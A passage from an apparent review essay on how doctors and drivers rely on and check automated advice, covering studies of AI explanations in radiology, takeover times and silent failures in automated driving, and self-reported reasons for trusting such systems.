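*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) attributes these mixed results to a single cause, arguing that an explanation helps a person make a decision only as far as it lets them verify the answer. Its main example is a maze. If software reports only that a maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to check. If the software also draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall.

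Many problems in computer science may take an enormous search to solve, but a proposed solution is quick to check. Most explanations of AI advice do not give people a similarly quick way to check the advice. If software highlights the words that led it to call a film review positive, a reader still has to read the review to know whether the software was right.

Fok and Weld listed 29 tests of explanations from earlier research. In the five where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and if they already knew the results, that could have influenced their judgments.

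Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people. Participants said which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was usually 80% accurate. When the AI was wrong, the route it highlighted went through a wall.

Highlighted routes made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers in large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but made no detectable difference in small or medium mazes, which people could solve fairly easily. When the AI gave the same route in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted as many wrong answers as with no explanation, presumably because the words were so tedious to follow through the maze. In a test with 15 people, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. People also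 accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents per correct maze instead of one cent.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. In a simple form, checking is worthwhile when

c < p × q × L

where *c* is the cost of checking, *p* the chance that the AI is wrong, *q* the chance that checking would reveal the error and *L* the loss from accepting it. A useful explanation lowers *c* or raises *q*. It also has to make checking cheaper than doing the whole task again, or people have no reason to use it.

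In the earlier screening example, about one unflagged mammogram in 1,900 contained a cancer. If checking a mammogram takes 30 seconds and always reveals a cancer when there is one, a radiologist finds one cancer for about every 16 hours of checking. The checking is clearly worth it for the patient. But the radiologist spends the 30 seconds every time and very rarely sees a benefit, so she may check less than she should even if she cares a great deal about not missing cancers.

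The verification account fits several of the medical results. In the experiment with boxes and typical examples, boxes helped most on a rib fracture. With correct advice and a box, 64% of doctors diagnosed it correctly, compared with 46% of those who saw a typical example. A rib fracture can be hard to find but easy to recognise once someone points to it, like the route through a large maze. A box around a cloudy patch of lung is less useful, because the doctor can already see the patch but still has to decide what it is.

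It also fits the finding that text worked better with a heat map. The heat map shows where to look for what the text describes, which makes the text easier to check. But Kayser and colleagues' participants took 36 seconds per X-ray without an explanation and 43 seconds with both text and a heat map, so the explanations did not make reading the X-rays faster overall. Reading a chest X-ray may be more like solving a small maze, where an explanation can save little effort.

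A radiologist can dismiss a false mark by looking at one place, but she has to search the whole scan to confirm that it is normal. Similarly, a route that goes through a wall of the maze is wrong, but it doesn't show that the maze has no way out. Gaube and colleagues had to leave their one normal X-ray out of the analysis of marks because it had nothing to mark. The explanations that are easiest to check therefore help least with cancers the software has missed, which are the errors that did the most damage in the mammogram experiments.

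The account is less able to explain why some explanations do harm. An explanation that nobody can check should be useless but harmless, like the written routes, which left people no worse off than no explanation. Yet text explanations made Kayser and colleagues' participants more likely to accept wrong suggestions, and AI reasoning made Chen and colleagues' participants use less of what they knew. Explanations can evidently persuade people as well as inform them. This lowers *q* in the inequality above, since a person may check a wrong answer carefully against the reasons given and become more convinced that it is right. It could also make people underestimate *p* and decide that checking isn't worth the effort.

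Fok and Weld also distinguish two standards for relying on AI. Outcome-graded reliance corresponds to appropriate reliance, and strategy-graded reliance is close to justified deference. They prefer the second because two borrowers may submit identical loan applications and one repay while the other defaults, so nobody could have known to follow the AI on only one application. But they acknowledge that a person who always defers because of the AI's record cannot do better than the AI. To do better, she needs some way to recognise when it is likely to be wrong.

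### Whether the reasons have to be the real ones

An explanation meant only to help people check an answer doesn't have to be faithful to how the software reached it. Fok and Weld accept this for single decisions. A route through a maze is just as easy to check if the software found the exit another way and drew the route afterwards. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to predict how the software will behave on future cases.

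Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations in medicine on similar grounds, against critics who have called them "fool's gold" and mere rationalisations of what the software did. They reply that human experts' explanations often don't match the process behind their judgements either, yet people still rely on them. They also argue that a simplified or even false model can improve understanding, as idealised models do in science. In one experiment, post-hoc explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its input changed.

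They also cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which heat maps made radiologists 4.7 points more accurate at identifying lung lesions. Experts with explanations were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. This pattern did not appear in the experiment with boxes or in the comparison between GPT-4's short and step-by-step answers. An explanation can therefore help doctors tell good advice from bad, but the results for the neurosurgeons and for Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians show that heat maps don't do so reliably.

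One argument is that a person can justify a decision with a reason that didn't motivate it. Suppose a manager rejects a proposal to improve an organisation's technology because the change would threaten his own role, but says there is no money for it. If there really is no money, he has still given a good justification. Similarly, a radiologist can justify a biopsy by pointing to an irregular mass, even if the software flagged the scan for some other reason and the flag was what persuaded her. The patient needs the biopsy because of the mass, and another doctor can confirm on the scan that it is there.

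Hatherley and colleagues concede a problem with this example. The manager would reject the proposal even if money became available, so his stated reason does not reliably predict what he will do. The same problem is much more serious for a radiologist who is supposed to be checking software. She has checked the software's flag only if she would have rejected it had she found no irregular mass. If she would have ordered the biopsy anyway and written down a different reason, she has justified the biopsy without testing the software's answer. Anyone who accepts any good justification as evidence of checking will fail to notice rationalisation whenever the software happens to be right.

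The experiments offer some evidence on whether doctors use explanations to check AI suggestions. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists followed correct diagnoses 94% of the time when the step-by-step explanation contained errors and 91% of the time when it did not. They may have known the diagnosis already, but errors in the reasoning did not make them less likely to follow it. Kayser and colleagues found that the quality of written explanations affected accuracy less than the quality of heat maps did. Participants were better able to use a poor heat map than a poor written explanation as a sign that the suggestion was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues' defence is therefore more convincing for explanations that point to something a doctor can see than for written reasons.

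The comparison with human experts also has limits, because if people's explanations are unreliable, that is a reason to be cautious about both human and AI explanations. Hatherley and colleagues agree that AI explanations can encourage too much reliance and do not expect them to work alone. They recommend combining them with information about how a company designed and tested its software, how reliable the software is and where it tends to fail.

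Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, would go further and stop trying to explain opaque models to users after the fact. They want qualified experts to test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without making claims about how the system works inside. They also call this verification, but unlike Fok and Weld's version, it mainly establishes how well a system performs over many cases. Such testing could give a radiologist good grounds for deferring to software and warn her about the types of scan it handles badly, but she would still need another way to find an error on a particular scan.

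## Driving simulator and test-track experiments

Researchers study how drivers catch an automated car's mistakes by staging those mistakes in driving simulators and, much less often, on closed test tracks, because waiting for them to happen on public roads is impractical. Most of these studies measure how quickly drivers take control. Fewer examine why some drivers never take control even though they are watching the road.

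### The stages of a takeover

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical experiment with 57 drivers. A simulated car drove itself along a motorway while the driver did a memory task. Between 30 and 60 seconds into the drive, the car beeped three times and showed a text alert, seven seconds before it would reach a crash that blocked the lane. The driver had to take control, change lanes to get past and hand control back to the car. Each driver did this nine times, with the amount of traffic and the difficulty of the memory task varied between runs.

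The driver first has to notice the request to take over, then look up and understand the scene, including which lane is blocked and whether another car is alongside. The driver then decides whether to brake or steer. Getting both hands back to the wheel and a foot to the pedals can take longer than perceiving and thinking, especially if the hands have far to move. Finally, the driver has to regain smooth control of a car that the automation was driving a moment ago.

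Researchers usually stop timing before that last stage. They measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, which many define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. However, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, point to earlier experiments in which fast responses came with abrupt braking, large sideways movements and small safety margins. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, in *Automation Aftereffects*, report that simulator studies have also found that people drive worse for a while after automation, and more so after a long period of it.

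The speed and quality of a driver's response seem to depend on different things. In the experiment with 57 drivers, those who were more aware of the situation responded faster, but the quality of the manoeuvre depended more on spare capacity, which is how far a driver's ability exceeded what the situation demanded.

### From seconds to metres

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 98 metres. But the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

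That countdown shows a problem with treating takeover time as a measure of ability. Drivers who have more time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. In experiments that compared short and long warnings, the longer warning added an average of 1.35 seconds to takeover time. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds, while watching something on a fixed screen added 0.29. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

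Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles but used the overall average of 2.72 seconds from the earlier analysis instead of calculating a new one. They also calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. Such reports usually come from test drivers, whose job is to expect failures, so the difference doesn't show that ordinary drivers are quicker on real roads.

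| Situation | Average time (seconds) | Distance at 130 km/h (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers reported by manufacturers | 1.14 | 41 |
| Urgent situations in the 129 studies | 2.25 | 81 |
| All situations in the 129 studies | 2.72 | 98 |
| Driver holding a device | 3.61 | 130 |
| Situations with little urgency | 3.95 | 143 |

Many experiments warn drivers seven seconds before they must take over, which is 253 metres at 130 km/h. If a stationary lorry blocks the road and the driver can only brake, hard braking at 8 m/s² takes about 82 metres, so it has to start within 4.7 seconds of the warning. The average driver holding a phone would brake about a second before that limit, but some drivers respond much more slowly, and they are the most likely to crash.

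The review by Liang and colleagues treats the warning time as the sum of the expected takeover time and a buffer. In the experiments it compares, researchers recommended warning times of 5 to 15 seconds, and the buffer averaged 6 seconds, more than twice the takeover time. With a much longer warning time, drivers may see no reason for the warning and take it for a false alarm.

### Failures without a warning

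All of this assumes that the car can detect when it needs help. In a silent failure, the car makes a mistake without warning the driver, usually because it has not detected a hazard. Drivers of Level 2 cars are responsible for catching such mistakes, yet only 34 of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected came from cases where the car made no request.

In experiments that tested takeovers both with and without a request, drivers were 0.58 seconds faster with one. Those 34 averages for takeovers without a request are nevertheless lower overall, at 2.40 seconds compared with 2.75 for takeovers with a request. This is probably because experiments without a request more often used Level 2 systems, whose drivers were supposed to be watching the road already. The averages also leave out drivers who never took over, which is the most dangerous response to a silent failure.

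In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, researchers made the simulated car drift into the oncoming lane on a bend or brake for no reason. They based the drift on test drives with Volkswagen and Tesla systems. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), drivers wore a virtual reality headset while their car overtook other traffic. The car failed to detect one of two motorcyclists and steered across that rider's path. The researchers varied the positions of the vehicles so that drivers could not learn which motorcyclist was in danger.

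When the car issues a takeover request, it has already detected the problem. In a silent failure there is no warning, so the driver has to notice that the car's behaviour doesn't fit the road. The driver also has to judge whether the car is about to correct itself, and can get that wrong even while looking straight at the hazard.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on developing automated driving. Each sat in a car that steered and kept its distance almost perfectly as it followed another car around a test track for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. Then the car in front swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, which left the driver about three seconds to avoid it.

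In the first of three experiments, 30 drivers received only brief instructions to supervise, and the car braked by itself for an obstacle. Eleven looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only six steered around it.

The other two experiments tested whether better instructions and reminders would solve the problem. This time the car did not brake, but it warned drivers when they looked away for too long. Half of the drivers in the third experiment also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Drivers in the second experiment read a manual about the car's limits and their own responsibility. Those in the third had a 30-minute lesson, with videos, explaining that the car did not detect objects on the road.

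| Preparation and reminders | Drivers | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, reminders to watch the road | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Lesson, reminders to watch the road | 30 | 7 (23%) |
| Lesson, reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Total | 76 | 21 (28%) |

As intended, the reminders made drivers watch the road more, and nobody fell asleep. But 21 of the 76 drivers hit the obstacle, including seven who had their hands on the wheel. The differences between the groups were too small to distinguish from chance.

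Where drivers looked still mattered to some extent. In the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed glanced away during the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not crash. But about 15 of the 21 who crashed kept their eyes on the road throughout that time.

Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers did not understand that they had to act. The drivers had completed the first stage of a takeover, and many recognised the object as an obstacle, but they wrongly predicted what the car would do. One driver who hit the bag had been about to steer but expected the car to do so. Two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. A camera that checks whether a driver's eyes are on the road would not have flagged most of the drivers who crashed.

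Most drivers who crashed in the third experiment said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Waiting to see what the car will do can cause this. In the first experiment, the car began braking two seconds before impact. A driver who expected the same in the later experiments would not have known that the car wasn't braking until less than two seconds remained. Urgent takeovers take 2.25 seconds on average, so even an attentive driver who was willing to intervene could run out of time. In later test-track work, drivers responded more safely to the same event when the car requested a takeover beforehand, which removes the doubt about who will act.

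Another possibility is that some drivers looked at the obstacle without taking it in. It was briefly visible in a bend 14 seconds before they reached it. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had not noticed it then, although their eyes were on the road ahead. But this can't easily explain why they did not avoid it in the last three seconds, when it was in full view and the car in front had just swerved around it.

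Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. But they gave these ratings after the crash, so some may have cited trust to rationalise having done nothing, and a driver who froze might sincerely remember having trusted the car. Ratings collected just before the obstacle appeared would have been stronger evidence.

If the drivers did follow the car because they trusted it, their trust was not justified deference. They cited how steadily it had kept its lane and its distance. Half an hour of steady driving is decent evidence that a car can follow another car, but almost no evidence about whether it can avoid a rubbish bag, and the drivers who had taken the lesson knew that it could not detect one. The drive seems to have influenced these drivers more than the lesson, which most had taken between a day and two weeks earlier. One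 surprise was not enough to correct drivers' impression of the car either. In the second experiment, the car drifted out of its lane 15 minutes before it reached the bag. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing about the drift, and five went on to hit the bag.

The experiment doesn't show how many extra crashes the automation caused, because nobody drove the same route manually. Some manual drivers might also have hit an object that appeared three seconds ahead. The participants knew they were in a test, with two staff members in the car, and some said that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous, so 28% is a poor estimate of what would happen on a public road. These limitations don't undermine the finding that drivers can watch the road, hold the wheel and still leave the car to deal with an obstacle it cannot detect.

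### Trust and where drivers look

Trust can also affect the first stage of a takeover by changing where drivers look. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 34 people in a simulator built around a real Peugeot. The simulated car had a Level 3 system that repeatedly took control and gave it back. Unlike in most such experiments, the drivers had no secondary task.

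In one experiment, drivers spent about as much time looking through the windscreen in automated driving as in manual driving. But in an earlier experiment that Cai and colleagues cite, drivers who could do other things looked at the road 75% of the time when driving manually and 41% when the car was driving. Drivers may look away from the road during automated driving mainly because they are free to do something else.

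The drivers looked more at a tablet that displayed information about the automation, and those who reported more trust looked at it for longer. According to the ratios Cai and colleagues report, drivers looked at the tablet about five times as much during handovers as during automated driving, although they describe attention to it as higher during automated driving.

The tablet showed upcoming roadworks, the speed limit and how well the car could detect its surroundings, so a driver reading it was in a sense supervising the car rather than being distracted. But this kind of supervision is weak because it relies on what the car detects. If the car fails to detect a motorcyclist, the screen cannot show one, and a driver who trusts the screen more than the view through the windscreen will miss the motorcyclist too.

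The link between trust and gaze is weak evidence that trust changes what drivers do. The measure of trust was one question, which 34 people answered after the drive. Trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how long they looked at the tablet during automated driving. People who found the tablet useful may have come to trust the car because of it.

### Cars that explain themselves

A car can also tell the driver what it is doing and why. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo et al., 2015) tested spoken messages in a simulator with automatic braking. Some drivers heard only what the car was about to do, such as "The car is braking", some heard only the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", and some heard both.

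Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason drove better and liked the messages more. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings. The messages that people prefer are therefore not necessarily the safest, and the same is true of the written explanations that doctors ranked highest.

One interpretation is that explanations help when people can verify them. "Obstacle ahead" tells the driver to look for something she can check herself, whereas "The car is braking" gives her nothing to look for and suggests that the car is handling the situation. But the car was acting correctly when it gave these messages. In a silent failure there would be no message, and a driver used to hearing about every obstacle might take the silence to mean that the road was clear. Readers who missed unmarked cancers may have made a similar inference.

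Kaufman and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested how wrong explanations affected 232 people acting as passengers in a simulated self-driving car. The car drove the same way whether its explanations were right or wrong, but wrong explanations made people less comfortable relying on it and less confident in its ability to drive. The effect was larger for more serious errors and in situations where more harm was possible.

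These passengers lost confidence when explanations contained errors, unlike the radiologists who followed GPT-4's correct diagnoses just as often despite errors in its explanation. Whether the passengers were right to lose confidence depends on how faithfully the explanations reflect the system driving the car. An explanation that calls a cyclist a pedestrian is a reason to doubt the driving if the error comes from the perception system that steers the car, but not if it comes only from a separate program that writes the explanations.

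Kaufman and colleagues measured what people reported but not whether they would have taken the wheel. Feng notes that passengers can rate a car favourably while trying to get round its restriction on speeding, and that drivers can rate takeover information highly without becoming more aware of the situation.

### Danger, duration and surprise

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues analysed used real cars. Nobody can be hurt in a simulated crash, so participants may feel less need to hurry. Zhang and colleagues consider simulators more reliable for the direction of an effect than for its size. The finding that holding a phone slows drivers' responses is therefore more reliable than the estimate of 1.33 seconds for the delay.

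Most sessions are also too short for drivers to form the habits that develop over months of owning a car. Drivers who are asked to take over within a minute of setting off have barely had time to stop paying attention. Wang and colleagues used 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving to make participants tired, and one driver fell asleep during Victor and colleagues' half-hour drive. But even half an hour is too short to show whether someone who had used the car every day for a year would be more complacent or would have learned what it cannot do.

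The frequency of failures probably biases the results most. A driver who takes over nine times in one visit knows that another request is coming. Zhang and colleagues found that people took over about a second faster the second time, and a car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres in a second. Of the 129 studies they analysed, 92 tested the same people under more than one condition. Severe crashes are rare on real roads. Victor and colleagues cite one severe or fatal crash per 39.1 million kilometres driven in Sweden. The average response in the laboratory could therefore be faster than that of a driver who has not needed to intervene for months, even if the lack of danger makes other participants too slow.

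Researchers can avoid this by giving each participant only one unexpected failure, but then each participant provides only one result. Victor and colleagues needed 76 people, a test track and a robot-controlled car to observe 21 crashes. Even if the test had been perfectly realistic, that result would be compatible with a true crash rate from about 19% to 39%.

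## What clinicians and drivers say about their own reliance

The drivers who hit the obstacle in Victor and colleagues' experiment rated their trust in the car only after the collision, so they may have come up with trust as an explanation then. The same doubt applies whenever researchers ask people why they followed or rejected a machine. It is smaller when researchers also record what people did, as they have in several studies of doctors but rarely in interviews with drivers.

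### Three radiology departments

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina observed 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital over ten months. They spent more than 500 hours in the chest, breast and children's departments, took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews. The radiologists often explained their thinking to trainees as they worked, so the study includes many reasons they gave at the time.

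Each of the three departments had an AI tool that had done well in published tests, but its output came with no explanation. The radiologists formed an opinion before looking at the AI's result. In every department, the result usually differed from their opinion, and they could not tell why.

The chest radiologists were checking CT scans for nodules, small growths that can be early lung cancer. The AI often circled spots they had not picked out. They zoomed in on each one, scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the scan, changed the contrast and compared older scans. Three circled spots puzzled a radiologist the study calls Dr T. After examining them, he added two to his list of nodules and rejected the third. Dr F rejected two spots on another scan after recognising both as bits of bone that can look like nodules. When the software failed to load for one patient, Dr V messaged and then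 phoned the technician, and worked on another case while she waited. She then scrolled through the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote her report without the AI.

The breast radiologists each assessed more than 100 patients a day, averaging under three minutes per patient. They glanced at the AI's extra marks and dismissed them. Dr C could not see why the software had marked some calcium deposits but not others that looked identical. The radiologists also gave little weight to missing marks. Dr I said that if a radiologist had found something worrying, the lack of a mark was no reason to skip a biopsy. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, readers recalled fewer women with cancers that the software had missed. Those readers saw the software's output as they read, whereas Dr I was talking about a finding the radiologist had already made.

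In one of Dr L's cases, a colleague had called a patient back because of an area that the software had not marked. A week later, Dr L noticed the missing mark, examined the new images and judged the area benign. The software may have been right, which would make the recall unnecessary, but nobody had the long-term follow-up to confirm this. Dr L had also seen the software's output before judging the area, so her opinion was not independent of it.

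In the children's department, radiologists estimated the maturity of a child's skeleton by comparing an X-ray of the hand with textbook images for each year of age. The software gave ages such as 11 years and 8 months, which were more precise than the textbook allowed. Dr D put one boy between 8 and 9, and the software put him closer to 10. She said she would try to find out why, looked at the X-ray and the textbook again, found nothing new and kept her answer. The software filled in the draft report before a radiologist opened the case, so others may have seen its estimate before making their own.

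Lebovitz and colleagues call the chest radiologists' use of AI "engaged" and the other two departments' use "unengaged". Unengaged use includes both ignoring the AI and accepting it without much thought, but almost all the episodes they describe from those two departments involve ignoring it. The study is therefore better evidence of automation neglect than of automation bias.

### Why only one department examined the marks

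Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the difference depended on how much the AI reduced the radiologists' uncertainty, how rushed they were, and what other evidence they could examine. Enthusiasm and seniority do not explain it, since all three departments had welcomed AI, and senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways.

An AI's mark on a scan reduces uncertainty only if it helps with the hard part of the job. Chest radiologists worried most about overlooking a nodule, which a circle on the scan helps prevent. Breast radiologists found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was cancer than to find it, and an unexplained mark did little to help them decide.

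A radiologist needs other evidence to check the AI's answer against. On a CT scan, she can see whether a white spot continues into the next slice, as a blood vessel does, or stops, as a nodule does. If she has only a single X-ray of a hand, she learns little more by looking again. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that people benefit from an AI's answer when they can verify it easily. But the departments differed in workload, disease, images and software, so the observations can't show which difference mattered most.

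A radiologist can also examine a mark carefully and still be wrong about it, and nobody measured which department made fewer errors. Some quick dismissals were well founded. Dr Z, for instance, ignored a mark because the same mass had been there a couple of years earlier, which a colleague could confirm from the old images. The longer a chest radiologist studies a mark, the more chances she has to find something that seems to justify it. Lebovitz and colleagues acknowledge that professionals who routinely change their minds to agree with the AI may repeat its mistakes.

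The chest radiologists also found agreement with the software very reassuring. Dr W felt "very comfortable" ruling out nodules when the software had found none either. But Dr W and the software had examined the same scan, so they could both have missed a nodule hidden behind a rib.

### Spoken reasons and changed diagnoses

Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, uses the term "false confirmation" for cases in which a doctor and an AI make the same mistake. Rosenbacke asked 11 doctors to diagnose recurrent ear infections in children from past medical data, so this was not an imaging task. The doctors made 330 diagnoses in total, judging each case first on their own, then with an AI's answer, and then with an explanation as well. At each step they thought aloud, describing their reasoning as they decided whether to trust the AI.

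More than two-thirds of all errors were false confirmations, in which the AI agreed with a doctor's wrong diagnosis. The doctors had made these errors before seeing the AI's answer, but its agreement may have stopped them from correcting their diagnoses, since their comments suggested that they then looked no further. In several other cases, the AI led doctors to give up a correct diagnosis for its wrong one. Some doctors also stuck to a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right, which Rosenbacke attributes to commitment to their first answer.

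This method shows when a doctor changed her mind and what she said about it at that moment, which is much better than asking her a week later. But the explanation always came last, so a change of mind after she saw it could also have come from looking at the case a third time. The reason she gave is still only her own account of what persuaded her.

In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) recorded the decisions and opinions of eight radiologists who looked for prostate cancer on MRI scans. Each radiologist judged 75 patients, saw the AI's verdict and its outline of any tumour, and then gave a final answer. Tissue tests supplied the correct answers. The AI was right for 69.3% of patients, while the radiologists were right for 63.2% on their own and 66.2% after seeing its verdict.

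The radiologists initially disagreed with the AI on 181 of their 600 readings and changed their answer on 37 of those (20%). They switched on 29 of the 109 disagreements in which the AI was right (27%) and 8 of the 72 in which it was wrong (11%). They were therefore too reluctant to switch, but they could to some extent tell good advice from bad.

In a survey afterwards, the radiologists rated the AI's accuracy 2.4 out of 5 on average. They said it helped most in ambiguous cases and with tumours in awkward parts of the prostate, but complained that it marked healthy tissue and missed tumours. The first complaint was accurate, because the AI had flagged 19 of the 52 patients without significant cancer. But the radiologists had flagged about 23 of the 52 on average when working alone, so the AI's oversensitivity was a poor reason to prefer their own judgement.

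At least 30 days later, the radiologists saw figures comparing their accuracy with the AI's and had to answer a question about the figures. They then read 100 cases, half of them repeats, with the AI's output visible from the start. Their average rating of its accuracy fell to 2.1, and their trust fell from 3 to 2.5. Yet their final answers matched the AI's in 78.4% of cases, slightly more than the 75.5% in the first round. The AI was more accurate on the second set, which could account for the increase.

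*Human-AI Decision Making with Case Studies in Radiology* (Chen, 2025), by the study's lead researcher, later reanalysed the 50 repeated cases and concluded that the radiologists had relied on the AI more appropriately the second time, although their accuracy had not improved. Their stated trust was a poor guide to this change. The low ratings may still have been reasonable, since an AI that is wrong about three patients in ten may deserve 2 out of 5, even from a radiologist who is wrong more often. The radiologists took the survey after all the cases, so their answers can't show why they changed a decision about any particular patient.

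### Reasons that would fit any output

Radiologists justify findings in a recognisable way. Kaufman and Kirsh (2023), in *Explainable AI And Visual Reasoning*, recorded seven radiologists and six trainees explaining 12 chest X-rays to colleagues. The speakers pointed to a region, described it in technical terms and said what disease it suggested. They also added doubts, alternatives or a next step. Kaufman and Kirsh want AI explanations to follow the same sequence because a heat map doesn't provide this chain of evidence.

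Each step gives a colleague something to check, but a radiologist who had simply accepted an AI's mark could go through the same steps and sound just as convincing.

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether people would accept and justify output that made no sense. The participants were data scientists, who build and check models, not clinicians. They used interpretability tools, which chart how much each factor, such as age, contributes to a model's predictions. The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

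The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. Only 4 of the 11 data scientists they observed questioned the spike. One said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and added that it made sense. Another ran further tests on the same faulty data, got the same pattern and concluded that nothing was wrong. On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

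Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with switched labels, which made the least important factors look the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had not ignored the charts. But they rated the model about as ready for use as the others did, and were no more likely to voice suspicions. One explained a mislabeled chart by reasoning that a married, white, college-educated person with a full-time job would have a high income, "which makes actual sense". The reasoning is plausible, but the participant seems to have drawn on general knowledge about income, much as Nisbett and Wilson's students did when they explained their choice of detergent.

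Participants with more machine learning experience gave the model lower readiness ratings. Most participants struggled to read the charts, and about half misunderstood what the scores meant. Radiologists know chest X-rays far better than these participants knew the charts, so we can't assume that the same proportion of radiologists would miss faults. But the experiment shows that people can explain an error away even when they have technical training and a tool designed to expose errors.

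### What Tesla drivers admit

Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, interviewed 103 Tesla users. Autopilot was meant for motorways, and FSD Beta was a test version of Full Self-Driving that also worked on city streets. Drivers said they became complacent with Autopilot over time, as their eyes, hands and feet relaxed and their minds wandered. Some had slept at the wheel or put weights on it to drive hands-free. Drivers regarded FSD Beta as unfinished and said it needed constant supervision.

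Watching the less reliable system more closely is sensible, but Autopilot's good record on the motorway does not justify looking away in a Level 2 car.

Some of these behaviours leave more room for rationalisation than others. A driver has to decide to put a weight on the steering wheel, so she may well have had a reason beforehand. Drivers don't decide to let their minds wander in the same way, so if a driver whose attention has drifted says that the road was quiet and the car was coping, she probably thought of that justification afterwards.

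Drivers' explanations of odd manoeuvres are even harder to check. If a Tesla brakes on an empty road, its driver may say that it mistook a shadow for an obstacle. A radiologist can reopen a scan and show a colleague what the software marked, but the driver has already passed the shadow, and only data from the car could show what it detected. The driver may also have learned this explanation from other people. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) lists interview questions about where Tesla users learned to use the systems, and the possible answers include YouTube videos, online forums, friends and the manual. A driver who has watched many videos about shadows might blame a shadow whatever made the car brake.

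Researchers can reduce some of these problems by changing how they ask questions. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) reanalysed interviews with 99 drivers in the FSD Beta programme and used only the answers to open-ended questions, because the researchers wanted reasons that came up as drivers explained themselves. The interviewers also kept their involvement to a minimum to avoid influencing the answers. This approach helps with Stafford's objection that a strange question can produce a strange answer, but not with cases where a driver doesn't know why she looked away.

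The drivers in that programme had volunteered to try unfinished software, and the researchers recruited them through social media, so they were probably keener on the technology than most owners. Their interviews can show that people misuse Autopilot in certain ways, but not how many do. Admissions of sleeping or tricking a sensor are more believable than claims of careful driving, because they make the speaker look bad. Surveys of owners have the same weakness because they also rely on self-report, and drivers explaining a crash may also have legal reasons to shift the blame.

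### Actions and accounts

The studies differ in how much the researchers could observe for themselves.

| Study | What researchers recorded | What rests on people's own accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Lebovitz and colleagues | How radiologists examined or dismissed the AI's output | Why they found it useful or useless |
| Rosenbacke | Each diagnosis before and after advice | What persuaded the doctor |
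| Chen and colleagues | Answers before and after the AI's verdict | Trust and the AI's perceived strengths and faults |
| Kaur and colleagues | Responses to planted faults and switched labels | Confidence in the charts and the model |
| Nordhoff and colleagues | Only the interviews | Complacency, sleeping and weights on the wheel |

None of the studies of doctors varied the AI's answer on the same case and compared the reasons doctors gave, so the studies can't distinguish rationalisations from real reasons. The switched labels in Kaur and colleagues' survey come closest. Researchers could adapt the method used to study choice blindness by showing radiologists a false record of their earlier reading and asking them to explain it.

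## Medical imaging AI in routine use

Lebovitz and colleagues watched radiologists examine or dismiss AI marks, but nobody measured which of those decisions were right. Screening programmes and hospitals can check such decisions against what later happened to many of their patients. Their records cover hundreds of thousands of people whose care depended on the doctors' decisions. However, most of these records show how well doctors and software did together, and that result can be good even if the doctors rarely catch the software's mistakes.

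### Computer-aided detection in American clinics

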